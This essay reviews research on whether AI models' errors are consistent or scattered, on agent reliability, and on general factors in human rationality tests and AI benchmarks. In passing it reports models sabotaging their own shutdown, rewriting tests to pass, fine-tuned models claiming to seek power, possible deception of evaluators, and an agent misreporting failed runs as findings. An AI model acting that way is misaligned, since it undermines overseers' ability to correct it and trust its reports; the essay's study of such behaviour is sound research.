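Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

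This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as an explanation, but it doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model's answers vary more. On a given attempt, a model may keep reasoning because it hasn't settled between two answers. Some wrong answers may also take a long argument to reach, so that longer attempts end in a wider range of answers.

Raising the models' reasoning budgets through their settings is closer to an experiment on reasoning length, and it had the opposite effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets give models more room to notice and correct mistakes.

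Averaging also reduces random error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. But an agent that acts in the world often can't average its actions, because some, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Without correction, random errors tend to build up over a long task, much as a small chance of failure at each step does.

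### Larger models

The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the questions that needed little reasoning. It stayed level or rose on those that needed the most, but the trend was noisy. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence also rose with size for Google's Gemma 3 models, though not for Meta's Llama 3.

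The rise was clearer in small networks that the researchers trained themselves. They wrote an ordinary program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others, which makes the bottom harder to reach. They recorded 20,000 of these descents and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each step. The transformers had 47,000 to 5 million parameters. In the test, each transformer took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, relying only on its own earlier steps.

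Larger transformers finished closer to the bottom on average. The spread of their finishing points also shrank with size, but more slowly, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the forum user RobertM disputes what this shows about goals, arguing that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a tendency to do something else. The small transformers, which lost the path after a while and stalled, illustrate the difference. A transformer that stalls on the side of the bowl may be consistently wrong without having any tendency to go somewhere else.

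### Right eight times in nine

Graham and colleagues found a problem with the measure itself. They invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options, of which A was correct, and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' code:

| The nine answers (A is correct) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight A, one B | 1.000 |
| Four A, three B, two C | 0.997 |
| Three of each | 0.940 |
| One A, eight B | 0.125 |

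On a question with three options, a model that is right eight times in nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, slightly higher than a model that picks each option equally often. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores only 0.125.

This happens because of how the calculation averages answers. Letters have no squared distances between them, so Hägele and colleagues' main version for multiple-choice questions uses logarithms of probabilities. The code turns each answer into a list that gives the chosen letter a probability of almost 1 and each of the others about one in a trillion rather than zero, because the logarithm of zero would be infinite. It then takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities, which for nine answers means multiplying nine probabilities and taking the ninth root.

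If a model answers A eight times and B once, the geometric mean is about 0.05 for A and 0.00000000002 for B. The code then rescales these numbers to add up to 1, which gives A practically all the probability. The model's "average answer" is therefore A, which is correct, so its bias is zero and all of its error counts as variance, however rarely it makes a mistake.

Graham and colleagues give an approximate formula. Let *p<sub>g</sub>* be the share of answers that are correct and *p<sub>m</sub>* the share that match the model's most common answer. Then

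$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal, so the ratio is 1. For the model that usually answers B, the most common answer has a share of 8/9 and the correct answer has a share of 1/9, so the ratio is (1/9) / (8/9), or 0.125.

The asymmetry remains under a different formula for error. Hägele and colleagues report similar results with the Brier score, which uses squared differences and ordinary averages. Under this score, if a model divides its answers between the correct option and one wrong option, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy. The two models would score 0.89 and 0.11.

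These scores are defensible as descriptions of a model's mistakes. A model that usually gets a question right has no consistent error on it, so its occasional wrong answers must be departures from its normal behaviour. But the scores are misleading as descriptions of the model itself. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, which would score as extremely incoherent despite making almost no errors. A broken program that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent.

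The asymmetry can also make error-incoherence rise with model size. Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of stray answers, meaning those that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a test has ten questions and each model answers every question ten times. A small model always gives the same wrong answer to four questions and gets each of the others right eight times in ten. It has 12 stray answers and 52 wrong ones, for a score of 0.23. A large model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and gets each of the others right nine times in ten. It has 9 stray answers and 19 wrong ones, for a score of 0.47. The large model's answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is about twice as high.

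To see whether this mattered in practice, Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to Hägele and colleagues' data:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when a model spreads them more evenly over more options
- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

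On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They also fell on the science questions. The first three measures don't use the correct answer, so higher accuracy can't raise them the way it raises error-incoherence.

The same flaw is less likely to explain the results on reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions that took them longer, and lower accuracy tends to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose on these questions.

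Hägele and colleagues, who wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, said in a comment replying to RobertM that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. They said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, because they had not studied how few errors models make or whether the errors within one attempt agree with each other. They also accepted that they had overstated some implications for AI safety. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the conference's website still uses "incoherence". In their revised blog post, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and the result on long tasks their most robust finding.

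### Answers that no single agent could give

Varied answers don't necessarily indicate incoherence, even on a better measure. Graham and colleagues discuss two other causes, ambiguity and indifference. If someone asks whether to bring a coat without saying where she is going, a sensible adviser might assume Norway one time and Egypt another. The models that sabotaged their own shutdown may have resolved unclear instructions in a similar way. Indifference may explain GPT-4o's forced ranking of countries.

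Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours. Models could answer in their own words, so answering every time that a question was unclear would not be a contradiction.

The researchers put each question to a model 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the 20 responses into groups. Two responses belonged in different groups if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. The score is the entropy of the groups:

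$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of responses in group *k*. If all 20 responses are compatible, *H* is 0. If they split evenly into two groups, *H* is about 0.69. If one response contradicts the other 19, *H* is about 0.20. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the effective number of positions, which is 1, 2 and 1.22 in these cases, respectively.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 responses were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model.

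The results were very different for versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on narrow material. Safety researchers use models like these to study misaligned behaviour. One version, trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, averaged 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. Asked about goals its developers had not intended, it said in one response that it sought power and in another that it broke rules to make the world a better place.

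Another version of the model had learned harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had reported that it adopted Hitler's persona. It often identified itself as Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" A model with a stable persona would distinguish itself from the user.

This experiment provides some evidence that consistency and ability are causally separable. The insecure-code model's score on a standard school mathematics test also fell from 94 to 78 per cent, so its contradictions may partly reflect general damage. But the Hitler model scored 95 per cent, and two versions trained on politically slanted economics scored 94 and 95, so these three became less consistent without losing mathematical ability. Mixing the economics data with an equal amount of ordinary data restored the original consistency.

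Graham and colleagues designed the measure to detect only glaring contradictions, and they say that a low score doesn't show that a model is coherent. Their choice of questions may also favour the standard models, since developers train them to give firm answers about drink-driving and similar matters. These models might contradict themselves more on questions their training covers less thoroughly.

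### Reliability apart from accuracy

Long tasks require a different test, because an agent may reach the same result by different routes or fail after a good start. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research tasks, which required web searches and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks.

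For each task, the researchers calculated the share *p* of attempts that succeeded and scored the consistency of the outcomes as

$$(2p-1)^2$$

An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. The score is 0.36 if one attempt in five differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the attempts split three to two. An agent that always completes the same 60 per cent of tasks therefore scores 1, while one that succeeds three times in five at every task scores 0.04, although their accuracy is the same. Unlike error-incoherence, this score treats success and failure alike. A model that is right eight times in nine and one that is wrong eight times in nine would both score 0.60.

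Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether the agents coped with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and whether the agents' stated confidence matched their results. Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the research tasks.

The separate scores moved in different directions. Recent models were much better calibrated, but on the research tasks they were no better than earlier models at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some of the newest were worse. Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each attempt but carry them out in a different order.

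Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and therefore vary more between attempts. Another possible reason is that a model that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score, so weak models may gain points on tasks they cannot do. This could also help explain why Graham and colleagues found the opposite trend, since they used multiple-choice questions, where even a weak model sometimes picks the right answer.

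Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user. If an agent always fails at refunds, a company can give the refunds to a person, but if it fails at random, someone has to check everything. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of an agent that never fails, but point out that present agents are far from perfect.

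### Length, scale and goals

The best-supported claim in Hägele and colleagues' paper is that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors. Even RobertM, who rejects most of the paper's conclusions, thinks it could honestly have reported a result about task length. The link is a correlation, and the models date from 2025.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that larger models are generally less coherent. On multiple-choice questions, larger models contradict themselves less. On long tasks, consistency has improved little as models have become more capable, which suggests that coherence doesn't come automatically with scale.

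Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of coherence. A commenter on RobertM's post suggests that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. The commenter distinguishes "relative coherence", which is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could, from "absolute coherence", which is the ability to put many things together at all. An agent could lose relative coherence while gaining absolute coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also accepts that an entity may become more effective while becoming less coherent, if its abilities grow quickly enough.

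Hägele and colleagues also argued that coherent pursuit of a goal is unlikely to appear without considerable effort, because only a tiny fraction of possible systems optimise a fixed goal. RobertM replied in a post that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet language models do that well. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build agents that can finish long tasks.

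The claims about goals are the weakest. Of the four agents that could take 6 euros at once or try for 10 euros at a second step, the short-sighted and misinformed ones always take the 6 euros, so all their error is bias. The fickle and careless agents succeed more often than not, so practically all their error is variance on the logarithmic version. Error-incoherence therefore groups the misinformed agent, which has the right goal, with the short-sighted one, and the fickle agent, whose goal changes, with the careless one, whose goal does not.

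Training can also teach a model the wrong goal directly. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's average behaviour and what its training rewarded, and the other between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. For example, a programming model rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests. The researchers believe their own tasks had no serious mismatch of this second kind, so their results can't show how common such errors are. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, this mismatch will come to dominate, because more capable models will get better at doing exactly what their training rewarded.

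RobertM also objects that the paper basically assumes models don't deceive their developers. If a model pursued a hidden goal during a test, its errors would probably be consistent and count as bias. But if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, the researchers would have no errors to divide into bias and variance.

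## Whether the capacities vary together in people and in AI models

Models with nearly the same overall ability can guess at very different rates, and agents can become better calibrated while hardly becoming more consistent. These comparisons involve only a few measures at a time. To find out whether the capacities are statistically separable, researchers have to give many agents many tests and check whether the same agents do well on all of them. Psychologists have done this with intelligence tests for about a century, and more recently with tests of rationality. AI researchers have begun to do it with benchmark scores.

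### How factor analysis works

A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two scores rise and fall together across a group. Seven tests have 21 correlations between them. Researchers use factor analysis to try to account for all of these with fewer underlying variables, called factors. If one factor is enough, it is called a general factor.

A close relative, principal component analysis, is easier to calculate. It puts all the tests on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the group, which is the first component. If each of *n* tests has the same correlation *r* with every other, the first component's share of the total variance is

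$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

For seven tests, this gives:

| Correlation between every pair of tests | Share of the first component | Share of a common factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 60% |

With seven tests, the first component would account for at least a seventh of the variance, about 14 per cent, even if the tests had nothing in common, because each test accounts for that much on its own. A share of 31 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of a common factor than it first appears.

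The common factor accounts for a smaller share of the variance because it includes only the variance the tests have in common, while a component also includes some variance specific to each test. In a one-factor model, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If all seven tests have loadings of about 0.45, every pair has a correlation of about 0.2 (0.45 × 0.45).

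A large first component doesn't show that there is only one factor. Suppose two tests of probability correlate at 0.5 with each other, as do two tests of planning, but each probability test correlates at only 0.1 with each planning test. The first component then accounts for 42.5 per cent of the variance. It would account for the same share if all six correlations were equal to their average, about 0.23. But the second component accounts for 32.5 per cent in the first case and 19 per cent in the second.

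A general factor doesn't show that there is a single capacity, either. Suppose belief updating, planning and execution are unrelated across people. One test depends equally on updating and planning, another on planning and execution, and a third on updating and execution. Any two tests share one capacity, which makes up half of each score, so their correlation is 0.5. The first principal component accounts for two thirds of the variance, and a model with one factor fits the correlations perfectly, although no capacity affects all three tests.

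### Batteries of biases

Most tests of human rationality tempt people to give an answer that breaks some norm, such as a law of probability. Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, gave 243 undergraduates tests of seven biases:

- anchoring: letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate
- belief bias: accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable
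- overconfidence
- hindsight bias: thinking, once the outcome is known, that it was easy to foresee
- base rate neglect: ignoring how common something is
- outcome bias: judging a decision by how it happened to turn out
- the sunk cost effect: carrying on with something because of what it has already cost

The students showed all seven biases, but a student who was prone to one was not much more likely to be prone to another. The correlations were all below 0.20, so a first principal component would have explained less than about 31 per cent of the variance. An exploratory analysis produced two factors, but Teovanovic and colleagues doubted that these were robust. The biases also correlated below 0.25 with measures of intelligence and with questionnaires about how much people enjoy thinking. The researchers concluded that a single-factor theory of rationality was not plausible.

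Low correlations can also come from poor tests. If a test gives somewhat different results each time the same person takes it, its scores can't agree closely with anything else. Psychologists measure this with a reliability between 0 and 1, and estimate what the correlation would be with perfect tests by dividing:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

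If two tests each have a reliability of 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.20 between them implies a true correlation of about 0.29. Six of the seven tests had reliabilities above 0.70 (hindsight bias was the exception), so the true correlations among those six could be roughly 0.29 at most. If all seven tests correlated at 0.29, the first component would account for about 39 per cent of the variance. Unreliable tests therefore explain only a little of the result.

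Other batteries have produced different structures. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, started with the six tasks of the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, which include abandoning a bad investment and applying a stated rule to choose between products. They found that these six could reasonably be combined into one general score. But when they added four tests of bias, two factors described the ten tasks best.

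They named the factors after two kinds of flaw in "mindware", the rules and strategies that people learn for solving problems. A mindware gap is a rule that someone never learned, such as how to combine probabilities. Contaminated mindware is a harmful rule or belief that someone has learned, such as a gambler's belief that a losing streak makes a win more likely. Someone could easily have one flaw without the other.

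In *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić found in two studies that a single factor best described the results, though it accounted for only a modest part of the variance. Its two strongest correlates were numeracy and actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own opinion. Erceg and colleagues concluded that tests of bias have very little in common, and that those two traits explain most of what they share.

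These three studies give little support to the idea that people who avoid one bias also avoid the others. How much variation the factors leave unexplained matters more than whether the best description has one weak factor or two.

### Is rationality separate from intelligence?

Tests of rationality might have something in common only because intelligent people do better on all of them. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that rationality depends on intelligence and also on whether people are inclined to think hard when an easy answer is available. Intelligence tests measure what people can do when they know they have to think hard.

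The best-known example is a puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, so a person who gets it wrong probably didn't stop to check. In the terms used for AI models, not checking would be closer to low goal-directedness than to poor planning.

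Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, describe several findings that support Stanovich. Myside bias, the tendency to judge arguments by whether they support one's own side, has little relation to cognitive ability. Among people of equal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), those with poorer decision-making skills have more bad outcomes in life. Another study found that questionnaires about thinking style predicted performance on rationality tests after allowing for scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, but explained only an extra 3 per cent of the variance. If the questionnaires are a good measure of the disposition to think hard, that disposition can't account for much of the difference between people's scores on the rationality tests.

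Intelligence may also reduce the need for such a disposition. In a 2018 study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, people with greater cognitive ability were more likely to have a correct first intuition. Someone who has practised probability enough that the wrong answer no longer tempts her doesn't need to resist it.

To test whether rationality and intelligence were distinct, Burgoyne and colleagues gave 331 people from Atlanta ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. The participants were aged 18 to 35, and about half had never been to college. The rationality tests were:

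- Conjunction: choose the likelier of two statements, one of which adds a detail to the other. Linda sounds like a feminist, but she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller.
- Stereotypes: guess whether someone picked at random from a group of 4 men and 996 women is a man or a woman, after reading a description that sounds like a man.
- Card selection: choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over the A but forget the 7, which would break the rule if it had an A on the back.
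- Diagnosis: estimate the chance that someone has a disease, given how common it is and how accurate the test is.

People who did better on the other tests gave less accurate answers on the diagnosis test. Burgoyne and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.24 among the four tests, but this figure ignores whether each correlation is positive or negative. If all four tests are scored so that a higher number is better, the average is only about 0.09.

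Guessing may be one reason. In one question, 1 per cent of people have skin cancer and a test for it is 99.5 per cent accurate. By Bayes' rule, someone who tests positive has a 67 per cent chance of having cancer. A person who guesses 50 per cent is off by 17 points, while someone who understands that the test is accurate but forgets that the disease is rare answers 99.5 per cent and is off by more than 32 points.

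The researchers left this test out and extracted a factor from the other three, with loadings of 0.86 for conjunction, 0.57 for stereotypes and 0.33 for card selection. Multiplying the first two loadings gives 0.49, which is the correlation between those tests, and the other two products match their correlations to within 0.01. This match isn't evidence for the factor, because a model with three adjustable loadings can nearly always match three correlations.

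The rationality factor correlated at 0.54 with a general intelligence factor from the ten ability tests, so the two shared about 29 per cent of their variance. A model that treated them as one factor fitted the data significantly worse. Because the correlation is between factors, it already allows for unreliable tests.

Burgoyne and colleagues then allowed the general factor to affect all 13 tests. The rationality tests still had something in common, with loadings of 0.73, 0.48 and 0.27 on a separate rationality factor. All three were larger than the same tests' loadings on the general factor. This is the best evidence here for Stanovich's view, but what the tests still share may be narrower than rationality. The two with the largest loadings both involve judging which of two statements is more likely, and someone who had taken a course in probability would have an advantage in both. None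 of the ability tests required knowledge of probability.

The study also measured attention control, the ability to keep a task in mind and resist automatic responses. Attention control correlated with rationality at 0.49. It fully explained why people with better working memory were more rational, and partly explained why people with greater fluid intelligence were. But attention control and fluid intelligence were so closely related that the researchers could separate them statistically only after dropping one of the attention tests.

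A twin study by the psychologist Timothy Bates suggests instead that rationality is not separate from general ability. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that Bates analysed the scores of 1,570 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test and several ability tests, including vocabulary and number problems. Adding a separate rationality factor did not explain the scores any better, and the reflection test was an excellent measure of general ability.

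Bates used data from twins to study why the scores were related. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half. If one twin's vocabulary predicts the other's reflection score better among identical twins than among fraternal ones, genes probably contribute to the link. Bates found that much of the overlap between the scores was genetic. This doesn't by itself show that the two abilities are one, since the same genes can affect several traits, but it fits with his other results.

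### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as rationality. Bates used only the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of numerical puzzles that tests whether people resist a tempting answer. Teovanovic and colleagues also used this test, and its correlations with the seven biases were all below 0.25. Bates may therefore be right that the test measures intelligence, even if Teovanovic and colleagues are right that tests of most biases don't.

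The strength of the general factor in Burgoyne and colleagues' study also depends on which tests are included. After correction for the tests' reliabilities, the correlation is about 0.87 between conjunction and stereotypes, 0.43 between conjunction and card selection, and 0.34 between stereotypes and card selection. The two probability tests therefore measure nearly the same thing, while the card test is largely separate. A researcher would find a strong general factor with five probability tests and one card test, but a weak one with one test of each kind.

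Reliability matters more in this study than in the one with seven biases. The stereotype test had a reliability of only 0.46, so the corrected figure of 0.87 is uncertain. People solved an average of 0.74 of the card test's 10 problems, and a test that hard can't distinguish between people who all score near the bottom.

Intelligence can also predict a person's total score on many rationality tests fairly well, even if it predicts their individual biases poorly. Stanovich and colleagues' own battery, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, has 20 subtests. According to Burgoyne and colleagues, its total score had a correlation of 0.695 with a short test of verbal ability. This can be consistent with the low correlations for single biases, because adding up the subtests averages out what is peculiar to each of them. For example, if 20 subtests have a correlation of 0.2 with one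 another and of 0.3 with ability, their total has a correlation of about 0.61 with ability.

Undergraduates have also been through a selection process, so they differ less in intelligence than the public does, and this narrower range lowers correlations. A correlation of 0.54 in the public would fall to about 0.41 in a group whose spread of intelligence was 70 per cent as wide. Burgoyne and colleagues' mixed sample was therefore more likely to show a link with intelligence than Teovanovic and colleagues' sample of students.

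An answer can also follow the norm a test is meant to measure and still be marked wrong. In the stereotype test, "woman" always counts as correct because women outnumber men by 249 to 1. But by Bayes' rule, a person who thinks the description is 300 times as likely to fit a man as a woman should answer "man", and would lose marks for it.

A common factor may combine several traits. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Simon Jackson, Sabina Kleitman and others in which three variables explained all of the overlap between the reasoning tests. These were fluid intelligence, how much weight people gave to evidence as it came in, and how much evidence they required before deciding. The last two had a correlation of only 0.31, so a doctor who gives each test result too much weight may still order plenty of tests before making a diagnosis. Both habits affect her beliefs, and a battery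 that measured only the accuracy of her diagnoses would not separate them.

### What economists find

Economists study some of the same biases, often by having people choose between real sums of money. *We Are All Behavioural, More or Less* (Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, 2023) examined 17 biases in a representative panel of Americans and found that people who had one bias tended to have others, especially after accounting for measurement error. *Econographics* (Jonathan Chapman and colleagues, 2023) measured 21 features of economic behaviour in 1,000 Americans and reduced them to six components.

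These findings are compatible, since biases can be positively correlated on average and still form clusters, as the tests of probability and planning do in the earlier example. The list in *Econographics* also includes features that aren't mistakes, such as generosity. We have no reason to expect generous people to be better or worse at judging risks, so including both kinds of feature makes a single factor less likely.

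In Chen and colleagues' supermarket study, people's consistency in experiments did not carry over to their shopping. A factor that links several laboratory tasks may therefore reflect only how people behave in laboratories.

### Capacities that the human tests leave out

Nearly all these tests concern beliefs. Base rate neglect is a failure of updating, the conjunction error is a form of incoherence, overconfidence is poor calibration, and the card problem tests whether people look for the right evidence. None of the bias tests requires people to make or carry out a long plan.

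Goal stability is almost entirely missing from the tests. The sunk cost test gives people credit for giving up a plan when its prospects are poor, but it doesn't measure whether their goals last. A woman who has paid for a concert and stays at home because she is ill gets full marks, whether or not she would still want to learn the violin next year.

The closest measure of keeping a goal in mind in Burgoyne and colleagues' study is probably one of the attention tests. A star flashes on one side of a screen, and participants have to look at the other side, where a letter appears for a tenth of a second. They have to remember the instruction while the flash draws their attention the wrong way. The investment agents that received emails from unhappy investors faced a similar problem, but for much longer. People with better attention control tended to be more rational, which is weak evidence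 that keeping a goal in mind goes with better reasoning. This may not hold for months of work on a project, since the test requires attention for only a few seconds at a time.

A person's score on these batteries therefore mostly measures how well they reason about evidence. Even a much stronger factor would show only that several skills of this kind vary together. It would not show whether people with good beliefs also make good plans and keep to their goals.

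### General factors in AI benchmarks

AI models' scores are much more closely correlated with one another than people's biases are. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a general factor that accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in performance.

The number of factors again depends on the tests. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found one dominant dimension and a smaller second one. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on the second dimension, which combined strength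 at working as agents with relative weakness at vision and mathematics.

General factors in AI models may look stronger than they are, partly because the samples are extremely varied. Models on a leaderboard may differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more, and larger models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but they probably have little to do with each other among ten-year-olds.

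Suppose each test score is the sum of an effect of scale, which is the same for every test, and an independent effect specific to that test. If the scale effect has three times the standard deviation of the test-specific effect, any two tests have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and the first principal component of seven tests accounts for 91 per cent of the variance. In a group of models of similar scale, the scale effect might have only half the standard deviation of the test-specific effect. The correlation would then be 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, and the first component would account for 31 per cent. Both figures fall only because the sample covers a narrower range of scale.

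Many models are also closely related, because developers often take a free model and train it a little further, and the result performs like the original on most tests. If a leaderboard has 1,000 models that are all variants of ten originals, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 1,000. Two independent skills would have a correlation stronger than 0.06, positive or negative, about one time in 17 among 1,000 unrelated models, and a correlation stronger than 0.6 about as often among ten. Treating related models as independent therefore greatly overstates the evidence for any pattern found.

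Benchmarks also overlap. Suppose four out of seven benchmarks test mathematics and correlate at 0.8 with one another, while the other three are uncorrelated with any other benchmark. The first component accounts for 49 per cent of the variance, the same share as if all seven correlated at 0.4 with one another. The loadings would show that this component reflects only mathematics, but a reader who sees only the percentage may mistake it for general ability.

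Long tasks create the same problem in another way. To repair a large piece of software, an agent must update its beliefs about the fault, plan the repair and carry it out. Running an experiment requires the same three capacities. Scores on the two tasks could correlate highly even if the capacities were independent, as in the example with three tests, so a general factor drawn from such tasks is weak evidence about whether the capacities vary together.

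The general factor is still real. A company choosing between a small model from 2023 and a leading one from 2026 can safely expect the newer one to be better at nearly everything. The factor is less useful for choosing between leading models from the same year.

### Models that tie on an index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A composite index like this assumes that one number can summarise the results, so it isn't evidence that the underlying abilities are one. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke the index down by subject for two rival models:

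| Model | Overall index | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 170 for mathematics, a record at the time. An index with more software tests and fewer mathematics tests could have reversed the overall order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The model ranked first overall on their benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

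Changing how the scores for different subjects are combined can affect the overall score more than replacing the tests. A commenter on one of Epoch's posts gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, which scored about 57 per cent on a test of ten cognitive abilities. Under a scoring rule that penalises uneven results across the abilities, it scored about 24 per cent.

Epoch has also compared models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models in October against the standards Epoch sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which nearly tied on the index, also tied on this work, with both meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

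Their successors did not. In November Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest models on its index, where they roughly tied. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. Neither they nor the other four models met the employee standard on any task, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The index also did not predict the change from October to November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2 at 174, ten points above Fable 5.1. If GPT-6.2 Astra was at about the same level, it scored around eight points above its predecessor, yet its average on work tasks was still 65 per cent. The averages may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch removes tasks that models have learned to do, which can hide progress. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task for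 this reason.

A gap of 17 points matters to anyone choosing between the two models, but it is compatible with a strong general factor. Suppose that, across all models, scores at work correlate at 0.9 with the index and have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points. Among models with the same index score, the standard deviation would be 20 × √(1 − 0.81), or about 9 points. Two such models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in six. Comparing models with the same index score removes most of the variation that the general factor explains, so the remaining differences are bound to look large by comparison.

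The mistakes Hong and colleagues describe reveal more about separate capacities than the averages do. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. The first mistake was in setting up the experiment, but the second was a failure of belief updating, because a faulty set-up would also produce blank answers. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In November they tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work. A benchmark that marks only final answers may reveal little about how well a model judges its own work.

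### Tasks that are hard for every model

OpenAI's agents also have very uneven results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human help. From August to mid-October, the estimated rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

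This difference in average success is not evidence of separate abilities, because it does not show that the correlation between them is low. Almost every pupil gets a higher mark in a spelling test than in a calculus exam, but the same pupils may still come top in both. To find out whether monitoring and coding are statistically separable, OpenAI would need to compare several agents and see whether those that were best at one were also best at the other.

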